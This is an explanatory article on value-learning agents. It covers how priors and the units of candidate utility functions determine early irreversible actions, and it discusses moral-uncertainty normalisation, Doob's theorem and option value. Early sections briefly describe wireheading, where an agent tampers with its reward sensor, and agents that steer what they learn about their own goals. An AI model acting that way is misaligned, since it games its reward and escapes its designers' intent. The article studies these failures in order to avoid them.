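# How a value-learning agent's prior over utility functions shapes its early irreversible actions

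## What a value learner is

A value learner is an agent that maximises expected utility while uncertain which utility function is right, and that updates this uncertainty as it receives evidence. Daniel Dewey proposed the idea for artificial intelligence in 2011 because nobody knows how to specify what people want precisely enough for a powerful machine to pursue it, so the machine would have to find out. Its designers still supply a set of things people might want and a starting probability for each. The machine acts on those probabilities until evidence outweighs them, and some of its actions in the meantime are irreversible.

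### Utility, probability and Bayes' rule

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, notes that such a function can express any preferences that are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the agent either prefers one or rates them equal. They are transitive if an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

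When an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it averages the utilities of the possible outcomes, so the size of the utilities matters as well as their order. For each action, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) describes maximizing expected utility as the de facto theory of rationality in artificial intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says that orthodox decision theory also recommends it, but adds that the advice may seem infeasible in ethical contexts.

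A value learner applies the same averaging to utility functions. For example, a household robot clearing a study might find a pile of old papers, which it can shred or stack in a cupboard. It has two candidate utility functions, meaning ones to which it gives some probability. "Tidiness" scores shredding at 10 and stacking at 6. "Keepsakes" scores shredding at −50 and stacking at 8. If the robot's designers set the probability of tidiness at 98%, shredding has an expected utility of 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−50) = 8.8, against 6.04 for stacking, so the robot shreds the papers. If they set it at 90% instead, shredding drops to 4 and stacking rises to 6.2, so the robot stacks them.

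That number is the prior, the agent's probabilities over candidate utility functions before it has any evidence. The revised probabilities are the posterior, and Bayes' rule gives the revision:

$$P(U \mid e) = \frac{P(U)\,P(e \mid U)}{\sum_{U'} P(U')\,P(e \mid U')}$$

Here $P(U)$ is the prior probability of a candidate $U$, and $P(e \mid U)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence $e$ if $U$ is right. The denominator adds up the product of these two for every candidate, so that the posterior probabilities sum to one.

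Suppose the owner walks in, takes a sheet from the pile and puts it in a folder. Say that a person who values keepsakes would do this with probability 0.6, and a person who only wants a tidy room with probability 0.1. The probability that the owner values keepsakes then rises from 2% to 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.098), or about 11%. Shredding now scores 3.5 and stacking 6.2, so the robot stacks the sheets instead of shredding them, provided the owner walks in before it starts the shredder. A candidate utility function with a prior of exactly zero stays at zero whatever the evidence.

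Everitt and Hutter (2016) describe an especially simple case in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent reaches a state of the world and receives a numerical reward. Each candidate utility function predicts exactly one reward for that state, so the likelihood of the observed reward under each candidate is either 1 or 0. A single reward therefore eliminates every candidate that predicted a different number, and the remaining candidates keep the relative weights that the designers gave them in the prior.

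### Dewey's proposal

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives numerical rewards and learns to maximise their expected total. Dewey argues in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that in the real world this method can only produce agents whose goal is reward. People may give rewards for things they care about, but they don't care about the reward itself, so a very capable agent of this kind would often act in conflict with what they want. Everitt and Hutter illustrate the danger with a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent program tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one alters its own sensor so that it always reports 1, a failure known as wireheading.

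An agent with a fixed utility function over states of the chessboard has no such incentive, but somebody has to write the function, which is feasible for chess and very hard for a goal such as making people happy. Dewey proposed giving the agent "a pool of possible utility functions" and a rule that assigns each one a probability based on what the agent has observed, so that observations serve as evidence about the goal. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, illustrates the difference with an owner who calls various actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner might come to maximise how often it hears the word, whereas a value learner treats the word as a clue to something hidden, and tricking the owner into saying it would only make the clue less reliable.

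Dewey's agent chooses its action by this rule:

$$y_k = \arg\max_{y_k} \sum_{x_k\,yx_{k+1:m}} P_1(yx_{\le m} \mid yx_{<k}\,y_k) \sum_{U} U(yx_{\le m})\,P_2(U \mid yx_{\le m})$$

The letter $y$ stands for an action and $x$ for an observation. The agent is at step $k$ of $m$. The history so far is $yx_{<k}$, and a complete history, from the first action to the last observation, is $yx_{\le m}$. The first distribution, $P_1$, is the agent's model of the world. It gives the probability of each complete history, given the past and the action under consideration. The second, $P_2$, gives the probability that a candidate $U$ is the right utility function, given a complete history. For each possible history, the inner sum adds up its utility under every candidate, weighted by $P_2$. The outer sum adds up these results, weighted by the probability of each history. "Arg max" means that the agent takes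 the action with the largest total.

$P_2$ depends on the complete history, including the part that has not happened yet, so the agent scores each possible future by the candidate utility functions that the evidence in that future would support. An action that brings useful evidence early tends to score well, because later actions can then follow the better-supported candidates. A simpler agent might score every future by its current probabilities and recompute them at each step, but Everitt and Hutter point out that it would then be optimising a different utility function at every step.

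If the agent expects to learn nothing more, $P_2$ is the same for every future, and the inner sum becomes a fixed weighted average of the candidates, called the mean utility. The shredding robot in the example above was maximising this average, because its calculation left out the possibility that the owner would walk in.

Dewey remarked that designing the distributions and the pool is crucial and nontrivial. A designer who cannot write down the right utility function must instead write down a pool that contains it, or something close enough, and a rule that gives each member a probability for every possible course of observations. A commenter on *Superintelligence 21* asked why anyone should expect to produce a pool with an adequate member, and the post lists the choice of prior as a topic for further research. Everitt and Hutter counted Dewey's paper among value-learning suggestions that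 had been "speculative or vague". Their own more concrete scheme also needs a prior over utility functions, and they left open how to specify it robustly. The formalism is also still being developed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, to utility functions that score whole histories, as Dewey's do. Some hypotheses in such an agent's model of the world predict only the beginning of a history, so the designer has to decide how to value a history that breaks off. The break can be interpreted as a chance of death or as total ignorance of what follows.

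### When the agent can steer what it learns

$P_2$ must also be well-behaved. According to *value learners and wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Dewey noted that the agent then cannot deliberately raise the probability of one utility function. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows what can happen when this condition fails, using the example of a child who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends. Banking is worth 10 to a child who wants to be a banker, and medicine is worth only 1 to a child who wants to be a doctor. If the parents are sure to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing which parent to ask, and a child who maximises reward will ask the mother.

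Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process uninfluenceable when the right reward function depends only on the environment, outside the agent's control. Learning then resembles ordinary Bayesian updating, in that the agent may expect to become more certain, but not more certain of a candidate it has picked in advance. Treating reward as evidence does not guarantee this. Everitt and Hutter considered an agent that updates on whatever its sensor reports, even after tampering with the sensor. Each update rules out the candidates that disagree with the reported reward, so the agent's expected utility always equals that reward, and it has the same incentive to wirehead as a plain reinforcement learner. To remove this incentive, they had to restrict the agent to actions that leave its expected posterior equal to its prior. In the one-action case they studied, the value of an action is then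 its expected mean utility under the prior, so the agent acts on the probabilities its designers gave it.

### Assistance games

Much of the later work on value learners includes the person in the model. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in a shared world. The human knows the goal, represented by a parameter $\theta$ of a reward function (a utility that adds up over time steps). The robot does not know $\theta$, but both players know the prior from which it is drawn, and both receive the same reward, set by the human's true goal. The robot therefore has a reason to learn and the human has a reason to teach, without either being added as a separate objective. The paper also proved that some best pair of strategies depends only on the current state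 of the world and the robot's current probabilities over $\theta$. Among later extensions, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a repeated version in which the human's preference can change from round to round, and gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for it.

An example in the 2016 paper shows the effect of averaging over goals. A person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and $\theta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on paperclips. After watching the person once, a robot can make 90 of either item or 50 of each. It will learn nothing more, so it acts on its average estimate of $\theta$. Above 5/9 it makes only paperclips, below 4/9 it makes only staples, and in between it makes 50 of each. A robot that is certain the person values both equally therefore acts the same as one that thinks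 the person is equally likely to want only paperclips or only staples. The second robot is sure to make only 50 of the item the person wants, when it could have made 90.

### Irreversible actions and posterior concentration

An irreversible action, such as shredding papers, is one after which some outcomes can no longer be reached without unacceptable effort or loss. Reversible mistakes can be quite harmless. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, in an assistance game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In one case the assistant built the walls too tall. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant inferred the right height and broke the rest. Each misplaced block took away a point and removing it restored the point, so the mistake wasted little more than time.

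The words "acceptable cost" make irreversibility a matter of degree and dependent on values. Someone can replace a shredded phone bill by calling the company. A shredded letter from a dead parent cannot be replaced, but that is a loss only under the keepsakes function. Because a value learner is uncertain about values, it is also uncertain about how irreversible its actions are. Keeping a choice open until the agent knows more has its own value, called option value, which the agent can weigh against the benefit of acting at once.

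The uncertainty lasts until posterior concentration, when evidence has put nearly all probability on one candidate, or on candidates that recommend the same actions. In the second case, an agent can act well without knowing the goal exactly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, give an example with toy blocks. A person and a robot take turns building one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. After the person lays the first block, the robot can place the second beside it or on top. Either placement is equally good for both shapes, so the robot's prior makes no difference at that stage.

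On the next turn, the robot's prior can determine which shape gets built. Suppose the person wants shape A and the alternative is shape B. One block is now on top of another. A requires the next block to go at the side, while for B the side and the top are equally good. The robot interprets the person's move as that of somebody working alone, which is the standard assumption in methods that infer goals from behaviour. It therefore expects a block at the side with probability 1 if the goal is A and one half if it is B. If the robot's prior probability for A is $b$, Bayes' rule gives a posterior of $2b/(1+b)$ after a side placement. A prior of 0.25 rises to 0.4, so the robot still favours B and completes it. Placing the block on top would be worse, since the robot would take it as proof of B. Whenever the robot starts with more than two thirds of its probability on the wrong shape, no move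 by the person can prevent it from building that shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac also offer a remedy, which is for the robot to assume that people choose their moves partly to teach. In the class of games they analyse, one move is then enough to identify the goal, whatever the prior. The harm in the block example therefore came from the prior together with a poor reading of the evidence. Somebody can still take a tower of blocks apart, but the same arithmetic applies to a robot at a shredder, where the evidence that would have corrected it may arrive too late. The question for anyone designing a value learner is what the agent will do before its posterior concentrates, and how much of that will be irreversible.

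## How the prior determines the first actions, and for how long

A value learner that expects to learn nothing more makes the same choices as an agent with one fixed utility function, the mean utility of its candidates. To see why, suppose that an action $a$ leads to an outcome $o$ with probability $P(o \mid a)$, whichever candidate $U$ is right. The expected utility of the action is

$$\sum_{U} P(U) \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\, U(o) \;=\; \sum_{o} P(o \mid a) \left[ \sum_{U} P(U)\, U(o) \right]$$

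The left side averages each candidate utility function over the possible outcomes, then averages the results over the candidates. The right side averages over the candidates first and gives the same total. The expression in brackets is the mean utility of the outcome $o$. Before any evidence arrives, this mean depends only on the candidates and the prior, so the designers could calculate it before switching the agent on.

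Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for assistance games in which a robot first watches a person and then acts alone. In their paperclips-and-staples example, the robot initially treats every value of $\theta$, the weight on paperclips, as equally likely. It watches the person make two staples, which it expects only if $\theta$ is below 1/3. It then acts as though $\theta$ were 1/6, the mean of the remaining values.

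Averaging over possible reward functions discards information about the agent's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) describe this problem in *Inverse Reward Design*, where robots treat a written reward function as evidence of what its designer wanted. A designer writes a reward function with only grass and dirt in mind, and the robot later encounters lava, whose value the evidence leaves open. If the possible values average to zero, a robot that maximises the mean treats lava as harmless ground. The researchers write in the appendix that such planning would "ignore the reward uncertainty we have worked so hard to achieve", and they use a risk-averse rule in their experiments instead.

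The equivalence fails when the agent expects useful evidence, because it can then plan to follow different utility functions depending on what it learns. In *Moral uncertainty*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent for which eating cake is worth €8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. This agent has a reason to study history. If the cake's value depended instead on a coin that somebody flipped inside a sealed box and then blew up, the agent could never learn the result, so it would always act on the average of the two functions.

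### Clearing an old building

Suppose an agent manages a site with an old building on it, which it can clear or keep. It has two candidate utility functions. Under $U_1$, clearing is worth +10, because it makes room for something useful. Under $U_2$, clearing is worth −40, because people care about the building. Keeping it is worth 0 under both. If the prior probability of $U_1$ is $p$, the mean utility of clearing is

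$$10p - 40(1-p) = 50p - 40$$

This is above zero when $p$ exceeds 0.80. An agent with a prior of 0.81 on $U_1$ therefore clears the building at once, and an agent with a prior of 0.79 keeps it. Few designers could say which of those two numbers better describes their own uncertainty. Above the threshold, the size of the prior no longer affects the action, so an agent that gives $U_2$ a 19% chance clears the building at the same time as one that gives it a 1% chance.

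If clearing gains $G$ under $U_1$ and loses $L$ under $U_2$, the agent clears when the odds on $U_1$, $p/(1-p)$, are greater than $L/G$. Here the loss is four times the gain, so the odds must be better than 4 to 1.

### The units matter as much as the probabilities

A utility function has no natural unit. Dividing every value of $U_2$ by ten doesn't change the choices of an agent that is certain of $U_2$, even between gambles, but it can change the choices of an agent that is unsure between $U_1$ and $U_2$. After the division, clearing is worth −4 under $U_2$, its mean utility is $14p - 4$, and the threshold falls from 0.80 to about 0.29. With a prior of 0.5, the agent keeps the building under the old units and clears it under the new ones, although neither its probabilities nor the best action under each candidate has changed.

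Shifting a utility function's zero point, by contrast, does not change the threshold. Adding 1,000 to both of $U_2$'s values makes clearing worth 960 and keeping worth 1,000, but the difference is still 40, so the threshold is still 0.80.

Boutilier (2003) raised the problem for software that makes decisions for users whose preferences it does not fully know. The software computes what he calls expected expected utility, an average over both outcomes and utility functions, and its decisions depend on exactly how each utility function is represented.

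Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, show how general the problem is. They use a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that the agent and all its candidates satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that whenever every candidate ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the agent does too. The agent's own utility function must then have the form

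$$U = c_0 + \sum_i c_i U_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

This supports averaging, since any other way of combining the candidates breaks one of those conditions. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights $c_i$. Hänni and Popper point out that you can get any set of weights by holding the probabilities fixed and rescaling the candidates. Dividing $U_2$ by ten has the same effect on the building as multiplying the odds on $U_1$ by ten. So where the candidates disagree, a designer who chooses the units carelessly is also choosing the first actions carelessly, even if the probabilities were chosen with care.

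### Comparing moral theories, and the swamping objection

Philosophers know this difficulty from the study of moral uncertainty, where a person is unsure which moral theory is right. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) treats a moral theory much like a candidate utility function. Each theory gives every option a number, its choiceworthiness, and by default the book recommends the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness.

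*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins, 2025) illustrates the method with a lottery winner who wants to give money away. On an impartial theory, a malaria charity scores 1,000 and the winner's family 10. On a theory of special obligations to relatives, the charity scores 40 and the family 60. The winner gives the impartial theory a probability of 0.4, so the charity's expected score is 424 and the family's is 40. But neither theory fixes the unit for its scores. Dividing the impartial theory's scores by 100 puts the family ahead, by about 36 to 28.

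Makins calls this the scale problem. He distinguishes it from the reference problem, which is that two theories may differ so much about what makes an act worth choosing that comparing their numbers is meaningless.

If the theories' units are set by a case on which the theories agree, the exchange rate between them depends on which case is chosen. Utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while prioritarianism gives extra weight to people who are worse off. Both imply that saving two people with the same prospects is twice as good as saving one. MacAskill and colleagues consider a drug that would give each of two patients nine more years, and a prioritarian theory that values a life at the square root of its length. If the patients are 16, saving one is worth √25 − √16 = 1 to a prioritarian and 9 to a utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian ones. If the patients are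 64, saving one is worth √73 − √64 ≈ 0.54 to a prioritarian and still 9 to a utilitarian, so one prioritarian unit equals more than 16 utilitarian ones.

Even with a natural-looking unit, one theory can determine the choice. MacAskill and colleagues quote a case from the philosopher Brian Hedden, in which a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. Total utilitarianism, which counts the sum of happiness, favours the policy, and average utilitarianism opposes it. If one unit of average happiness counts the same as one unit of total happiness, an agent that maximises expected choiceworthiness will choose the policy unless it is more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view. Hedden calls this crazy, and critics of expected choiceworthiness call the effect "swamping".

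MacAskill and colleagues reply that people accept the same effect when their uncertainty is about facts. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Until physicists had done the calculations, that unlikely hypothesis would have dominated any sensible estimate of expected utility, and nobody would have responded by giving less weight to the end of the world. On this view, a theory with more at stake should have more influence. Makins agrees that swamping and sensitivity to stakes are the same feature, but still thinks the results are wrong. He proposes that people ask how much they would desire an option if a theory were true, instead of how much value the theory assigns to it.

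Makins's remedy suits people, who already have desires and interests to consult. A value learner has only what its designers gave it, so the designers would have to supply the answers. Teller's case is also less reassuring for a machine, because the physicists could check the atmosphere hypothesis before the test, but a designer who gives one candidate utility function enormous numbers may have no similar calculation to check them with.

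### Normalising the candidates

Another response is to rescale every candidate utility function by a common rule before averaging. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating the best available option as equally good under every moral theory, and the worst as equally bad. He aimed to treat the theories fairly, like giving every voter one vote.

Giving every theory's scale the same range over all possible situations favours theories that sort nearly everything into two classes. MacAskill and colleagues describe a woman who is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose scale runs from saving 10 billion lives to forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She gives the other 1% to an absolutist view that forbids lying. Under this rule, a single lie is as bad on the absolutist view as those 10 billion lives of agony are on the utilitarian one. She should therefore refuse to lie to a murderer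 at the door, even to save her family, and this holds even if her confidence in absolutism is only 0.000001%.

MacAskill and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of a theory's values from their mean. The square root of the variance measures how far a theory is from being indifferent between all options, and a completely indifferent theory has no influence on the choice. They recommend equalising variance only for theories that cannot be compared in any other way. They tentatively calculate the variance over the options in the decision at hand, since nobody can survey every conceivable option.

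Either rule gives odd results for the building. When the only options are clearing and keeping it, equalising the range or the variance makes the gap between them the same size under both candidates. The threshold becomes 0.50, and the designers' judgement that the loss would be four times the gain is lost. If a third option is demolishing the whole street, worth 0 under $U_1$ and −400 under $U_2$, the agent would never take it. But the −400 widens $U_2$'s range and raises its variance, so normalising shrinks the loss from clearing the one building, and the threshold falls to about 0.09 under either rule. Adding the street to the list would therefore make an agent with a prior of 0.3 on $U_1$ clear a building it would otherwise keep.

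MacAskill and colleagues concede that removing an option nobody chooses can change what their rule recommends, and say it would be reasonable to find this objection compelling. Counting one option as two also changes the variance. They solve this by giving each option a size, so that two halves together count as much as the whole, but someone has to choose the sizes.

Normalising candidate utility functions over all possible worlds can let differences that don't affect the agent's choice set the units. In an example from *Intertheoretic utility comparison: outcomes, strategies and utilities*, one action leads to a known world and another to a gamble over a vast number of worlds, and the agent has no further choices to make. Only two numbers then matter for each candidate: the value of the known world and the expected value of the gamble.

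MacAskill and colleagues deny that any such rule can show how theories really compare. One form of utilitarianism might count only humans, while another also counts each animal as half a human. We would naturally assume that 100 humans are worth 100 on both views. But if the possibilities also include a world with 100 humans and 800 animals, worth 500 on the wider view, equalising the ranges cuts the value of the 100 humans on that view to 20, even though recognising the value of animals should not make people worth less.

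They suggest that comparisons may instead rest on something the theories share. This is the most promising approach for the building. Suppose both candidates value the cleared space at +10, and $U_2$ also counts the loss of the building at −50. The shared +10 fixes the unit, which makes $U_2$'s total of −40 meaningful. The method works only for candidates with a part in common, and it does not prevent swamping.

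### Compromise outcomes

An agent that averages over candidate utility functions can choose an outcome that none of them ranks first. The robot in the paperclips-and-staples example makes 50 of each if it is sure that the person wants only one of the two products but thinks each equally likely. Whether a value learner compromises in this way depends on its options and on the shape of its candidate utility functions. Suppose an agent can divide a stock of wire, with a share $x$ going to paperclips and the rest to staples. If utility is the share of wire that goes to the product the person wants, the agent puts all the wire into the product that is more likely to be wanted, even if the probabilities are 51% and 49%.

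If each further bit of wire adds less utility than the last, the agent divides the stock. Let utility be $\sqrt{x}$ if paperclips are right and $\sqrt{1-x}$ if staples are, and let $p$ be the probability of paperclips. The mean utility is highest at

$$x = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

At $p = 0.5$, the agent uses half the wire for each, which achieves 71% of the maximum whichever candidate is right. At $p = 0.9$, it uses nearly 99% of the wire for paperclips.

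A compromise may be irreversible too. Suppose the agent can also keep the building's front and clear the rest, which is worth +7 under $U_1$ and −5 under $U_2$. This option has the highest mean utility of the three when the prior on $U_1$ is between about 0.42 and 0.92. Choosing it over clearing reduces the loss under $U_2$ from 40 to 5, but having the option lowers the prior at which the agent starts demolition from 0.80 to about 0.42. If people care about the building as a whole, so that keeping the front saves nothing under $U_2$, the compromise is no better than clearing.

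Bargaining rules are designed to find a compromise between the candidate utility functions. The Nash bargaining solution chooses the option that maximises the product of $(u_i - d_i)^{p_i}$ over the candidates, where $u_i$ is the option's utility under candidate $i$, $p_i$ is the candidate's probability, and $d_i$ is the utility under that candidate if the negotiation fails. Rescaling a candidate multiplies every option's product by the same constant, so the candidates' units don't affect the choice.

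Hänni and Popper object that no fixed set of weights on the candidate utility functions accounts for all the resulting choices. Suppose two candidates, $u_1$ and $u_2$, are equally probable. One outcome is worth 1 under $u_1$ and 0 under $u_2$, and a second is worth 0 under $u_1$ and 1 under $u_2$. The Nash solution is an even chance of either outcome, which maximises $u_1 + u_2$. If the first outcome is worth 2 under $u_1$ instead of 1, the solution is still an even chance, but this now maximises $u_1 + 2u_2$.

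The agent's choice also depends heavily on the fallback. If the fallback is to keep the building, any chance of clearing it is worse under $U_2$ than no deal, so the agent never clears it, even with a prior of 0.999 on $U_1$. For the same reason, if the fallback is to clear the building, the agent always clears it, even with a prior of 0.999 on $U_2$.

### How much evidence outweighs a prior

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds. If the observations $e_1, \dots, e_n$ are independent once the right candidate is fixed, then

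$$\frac{P(U_2 \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)}{P(U_1 \mid e_1, \dots, e_n)} = \frac{P(U_2)}{P(U_1)} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid U_2)}{P(e_i \mid U_1)}$$

Suppose $U_2$ is right, and each observation is three times as probable under $U_2$ as under $U_1$. Each observation then triples the odds of $U_2$, which start at 1 to 999 if its prior is 1 in 1,000. Six observations multiply the odds by 729 and seven by 2,187, so $U_2$ passes even odds at the seventh observation and 99% at the eleventh. The agent stops wanting to clear the building once the probability of $U_2$ passes 20%, which happens at the sixth observation.

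| Prior on $U_2$ | Observations until the agent keeps the building | Until even odds | Until 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 2 | 7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6 | 7 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 12 | 13 | 17 |
| 2<sup>−100</sup> | 62 | 64 | 68 |

The last prior is less than one in 10^30, yet 64 observations are enough to raise it to even odds. The number of observations needed grows only with the logarithm of the prior odds against the truth, so making the truth a thousand times less probable adds only six or seven. This is the best reason to think that a poor prior need not matter much.

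How long this takes depends on the quality of the evidence. If each observation multiplies the odds by only 1.1, a prior of 1 in 1,000 needs 73 observations to reach even odds, and a prior of 2<sup>−100</sup> needs 728. Real evidence also sometimes points the wrong way. Suppose that on any given day somebody stops to photograph the building with probability 0.6 if people care about it and 0.2 if they don't. A day with a photographer triples the odds on $U_2$, but a day without one halves them. If people do care, an agent starting from 1 in 1,000 needs about 19 days on average to reach even odds. Repeated evidence counts for less, because a hundred copies of one petition are not a hundred independent observations.

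The rate at which evidence arrives does not affect when demolition starts. Even if a photographer appears every day, clearing has the higher mean utility for the first five days, so an agent that acts on current mean utilities will start clearing on the first day.

### What Doob's theorem guarantees

In 1949 the mathematician Joseph Doob proved that Bayesian learning finds the truth in the long run under quite general conditions. If a value learner has a finite or countable list of candidate utility functions, its posterior probability for the right one tends to 1, with probability one, provided that the right one has a prior above zero, the agent assigns the correct probabilities to observations under it, and an endless run of observations is enough to distinguish it from the others.

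The proof relies on the fact that a Bayesian agent's probability for a candidate today equals the average of the probabilities it might have tomorrow. Doob showed that a sequence with this property, called a martingale, must settle if it stays between 0 and 1. If the endless observations reveal which candidate is right, the probabilities must settle at 1 for that candidate and 0 for the rest. When the candidates form a continuous range, the theorem allows exceptions with a total prior probability of zero, and the true utility function could be one of them.

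These conditions are hard to meet when the evidence is human behaviour. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier results showing that many combinations of goals and ways of pursuing them fit the same behaviour, so some candidates may stay at their prior odds forever. It also cites a proof that, in some settings, tiny errors in the model of how people act can produce almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

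Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem describes only the limit and gives no time by which the agent must have learned anything. For any number of observations, some nonzero prior on the true utility function is small enough to keep the agent on the wrong side of its threshold throughout. The theorem also doesn't cover what the agent does in the meantime. Suppose an agent with a prior of 0.999 on $U_1$ clears the building on the first morning. Over the next two weeks, eleven people complain independently, and each complaint triples the odds on $U_2$. The agent is now 99% sure that it should have kept the building, and it is converging on the truth as Doob proved it would, but the loss is still 40. If nobody complains, and nothing else the agent sees depends on which candidate is right, it will never find out, because there are no photographers left to observe.

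## Irreversible actions and the value of waiting

The agent that cleared the building on the first morning acted on its current mean utility. A value learner that follows Dewey's rule also considers what it might learn later, so it can compare clearing the building at once with, for example, watching for a week and then clearing it unless people photograph it. If watching first scores higher, the agent waits, even without a rule to be careful.

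I. J. Good published the general argument for waiting in 1967. An agent that can gather evidence without loss before choosing cannot expect to do worse by gathering it, because it can always ignore the evidence and choose as it would have anyway. It expects to do better if some possible observation would change its choice. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) lists the conditions for Good's theorem, which include that gathering the evidence involves no loss and that the agent's choice does not affect the facts it is unsure about. An agent that acts irreversibly before gathering the evidence gives up this benefit, because it can no longer change its choice when it learns more.

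### The irreversibility effect

Economists worked out the consequences for land and public works in the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the development of natural areas. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would cut through public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they aren't risk-averse. An agent that acts on its current mean utility makes the same mistake.

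Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give a simple version with two periods. The owner of a tract of wild land can preserve it ($d = 0$) or develop it ($d = 1$). Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, but the owner of preserved land can choose again. The first period's benefits, $B_1(d)$, are known. The second period's benefits, $B_2(d, \theta)$, depend on an unknown $\theta$, such as the medical value of a plant that grows there. If the owner will learn nothing about $\theta$ before the second period, preserving the land at first is worth

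$$V^*(0) = B_1(0) + \max\{E[B_2(0,\theta)],\; E[B_2(1,\theta)]\}$$

where $E$ means the average over the possible values of $\theta$. If the owner will learn $\theta$ in time, it is worth

$$\hat V(0) = B_1(0) + E[\max\{B_2(0,\theta),\; B_2(1,\theta)\}]$$

An owner who preserves the land and then learns $\theta$ can pick the better option for each value of $\theta$, rather than the one that is better on average. The average of these best results can't be lower than the best average. Developing at once is worth $B_1(1) + E[B_2(1,\theta)]$ with or without learning, since later knowledge can't undo it. The prospect of learning can therefore change the owner's choice from developing to preserving, but never the reverse. This is the irreversibility effect, and the difference $\hat V(0) - V^*(0)$ is the option value.

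Fisher and Hanemann illustrate the size of the effect with a wild perennial relative of corn from the mountains of western Mexico. In their partly hypothetical figures, preserving its habitat has only a 25% chance of producing any benefit. The expected future benefits are \$3.1 billion from development and \$0.8 billion from preservation. The option value is still \$328 million, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. A planner who ignored the prospect of learning would develop the land if doing so had any immediate advantage.

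People also seem to take the value of waiting into account. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, varied how much information their subjects could expect before a later choice. The results strongly supported Henry's prediction that people who expect more information make less irreversible choices.

The two-period result assumes that the choice is all-or-nothing or, equivalently, that benefits are proportional to the amount of development. It also assumes that developing the land doesn't affect what the owner learns. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the effect holds more widely than economists had generally recognised. The effect fails, however, for decision makers who are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

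### Waiting before clearing the building

For the agent with the old building, which gains 10 by clearing it if $U_1$ is right and loses 40 if $U_2$ is, the unknown $\theta$ is which candidate is right. Suppose that the agent can also wait for a year and then learn the truth. Waiting cuts the gain from clearing under $U_1$ from 10 to 9, because the site stands unused for the year. After waiting, the agent will clear the building if $U_1$ is right and keep it if $U_2$ is, so waiting is worth $9p$, where $p$ is the prior on $U_1$. Clearing at once is better only if

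$$50p - 40 > 9p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{40}{41} \approx 0.976$$

Without learning, the threshold was 0.80, or odds of 4:1. It has now risen to 40:1, because the agent compares the possible loss of 40 with the 1 it would lose by waiting a year, instead of with the gain of 10. The size of the gain from clearing the building no longer matters, because the agent can wait and still get nearly all of it.

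With a prior of 0.90 on $U_1$, clearing the building at once is worth 5, and waiting is worth 8.1 if the evidence is perfect. Evidence about what people want is rarely perfect. If it points to the right candidate with probability $q$, and the agent clears the building only when the evidence points to $U_1$, waiting is worth $0.9 \times q \times 9 - 0.1 \times (1-q) \times 40$, or $12.1q - 4$.

| How often the evidence is right | Value of waiting | Option value | Choice at a prior of 0.90 |
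|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 8.1 | 4.0 | Wait |
| 80% | 5.68 | 1.58 | Wait |
| 70% | 4.47 | 0.37 | Clear at once |
| 60% | 4.1 | 0 | Clear at once |

The last row doesn't follow the formula because evidence this weak never changes the agent's decision. Even if the evidence points to $U_2$, clearing still has the higher mean utility, so the agent waits a year and clears the building regardless. This policy is worth $0.9 \times 9 - 0.1 \times 40 = 4.1$, and the option value in each row is the gain over 4.1.

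Delay alone lowers the value of clearing by 0.9, from 5 now to 4.1 next year. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) gives the corresponding rule for businesses, which is to commit to an investment only when deferring it costs more than the expected value of the information. The agent follows this rule by waiting only for evidence that is right more than about 74% of the time, so it waits at 80% but not at 70%.

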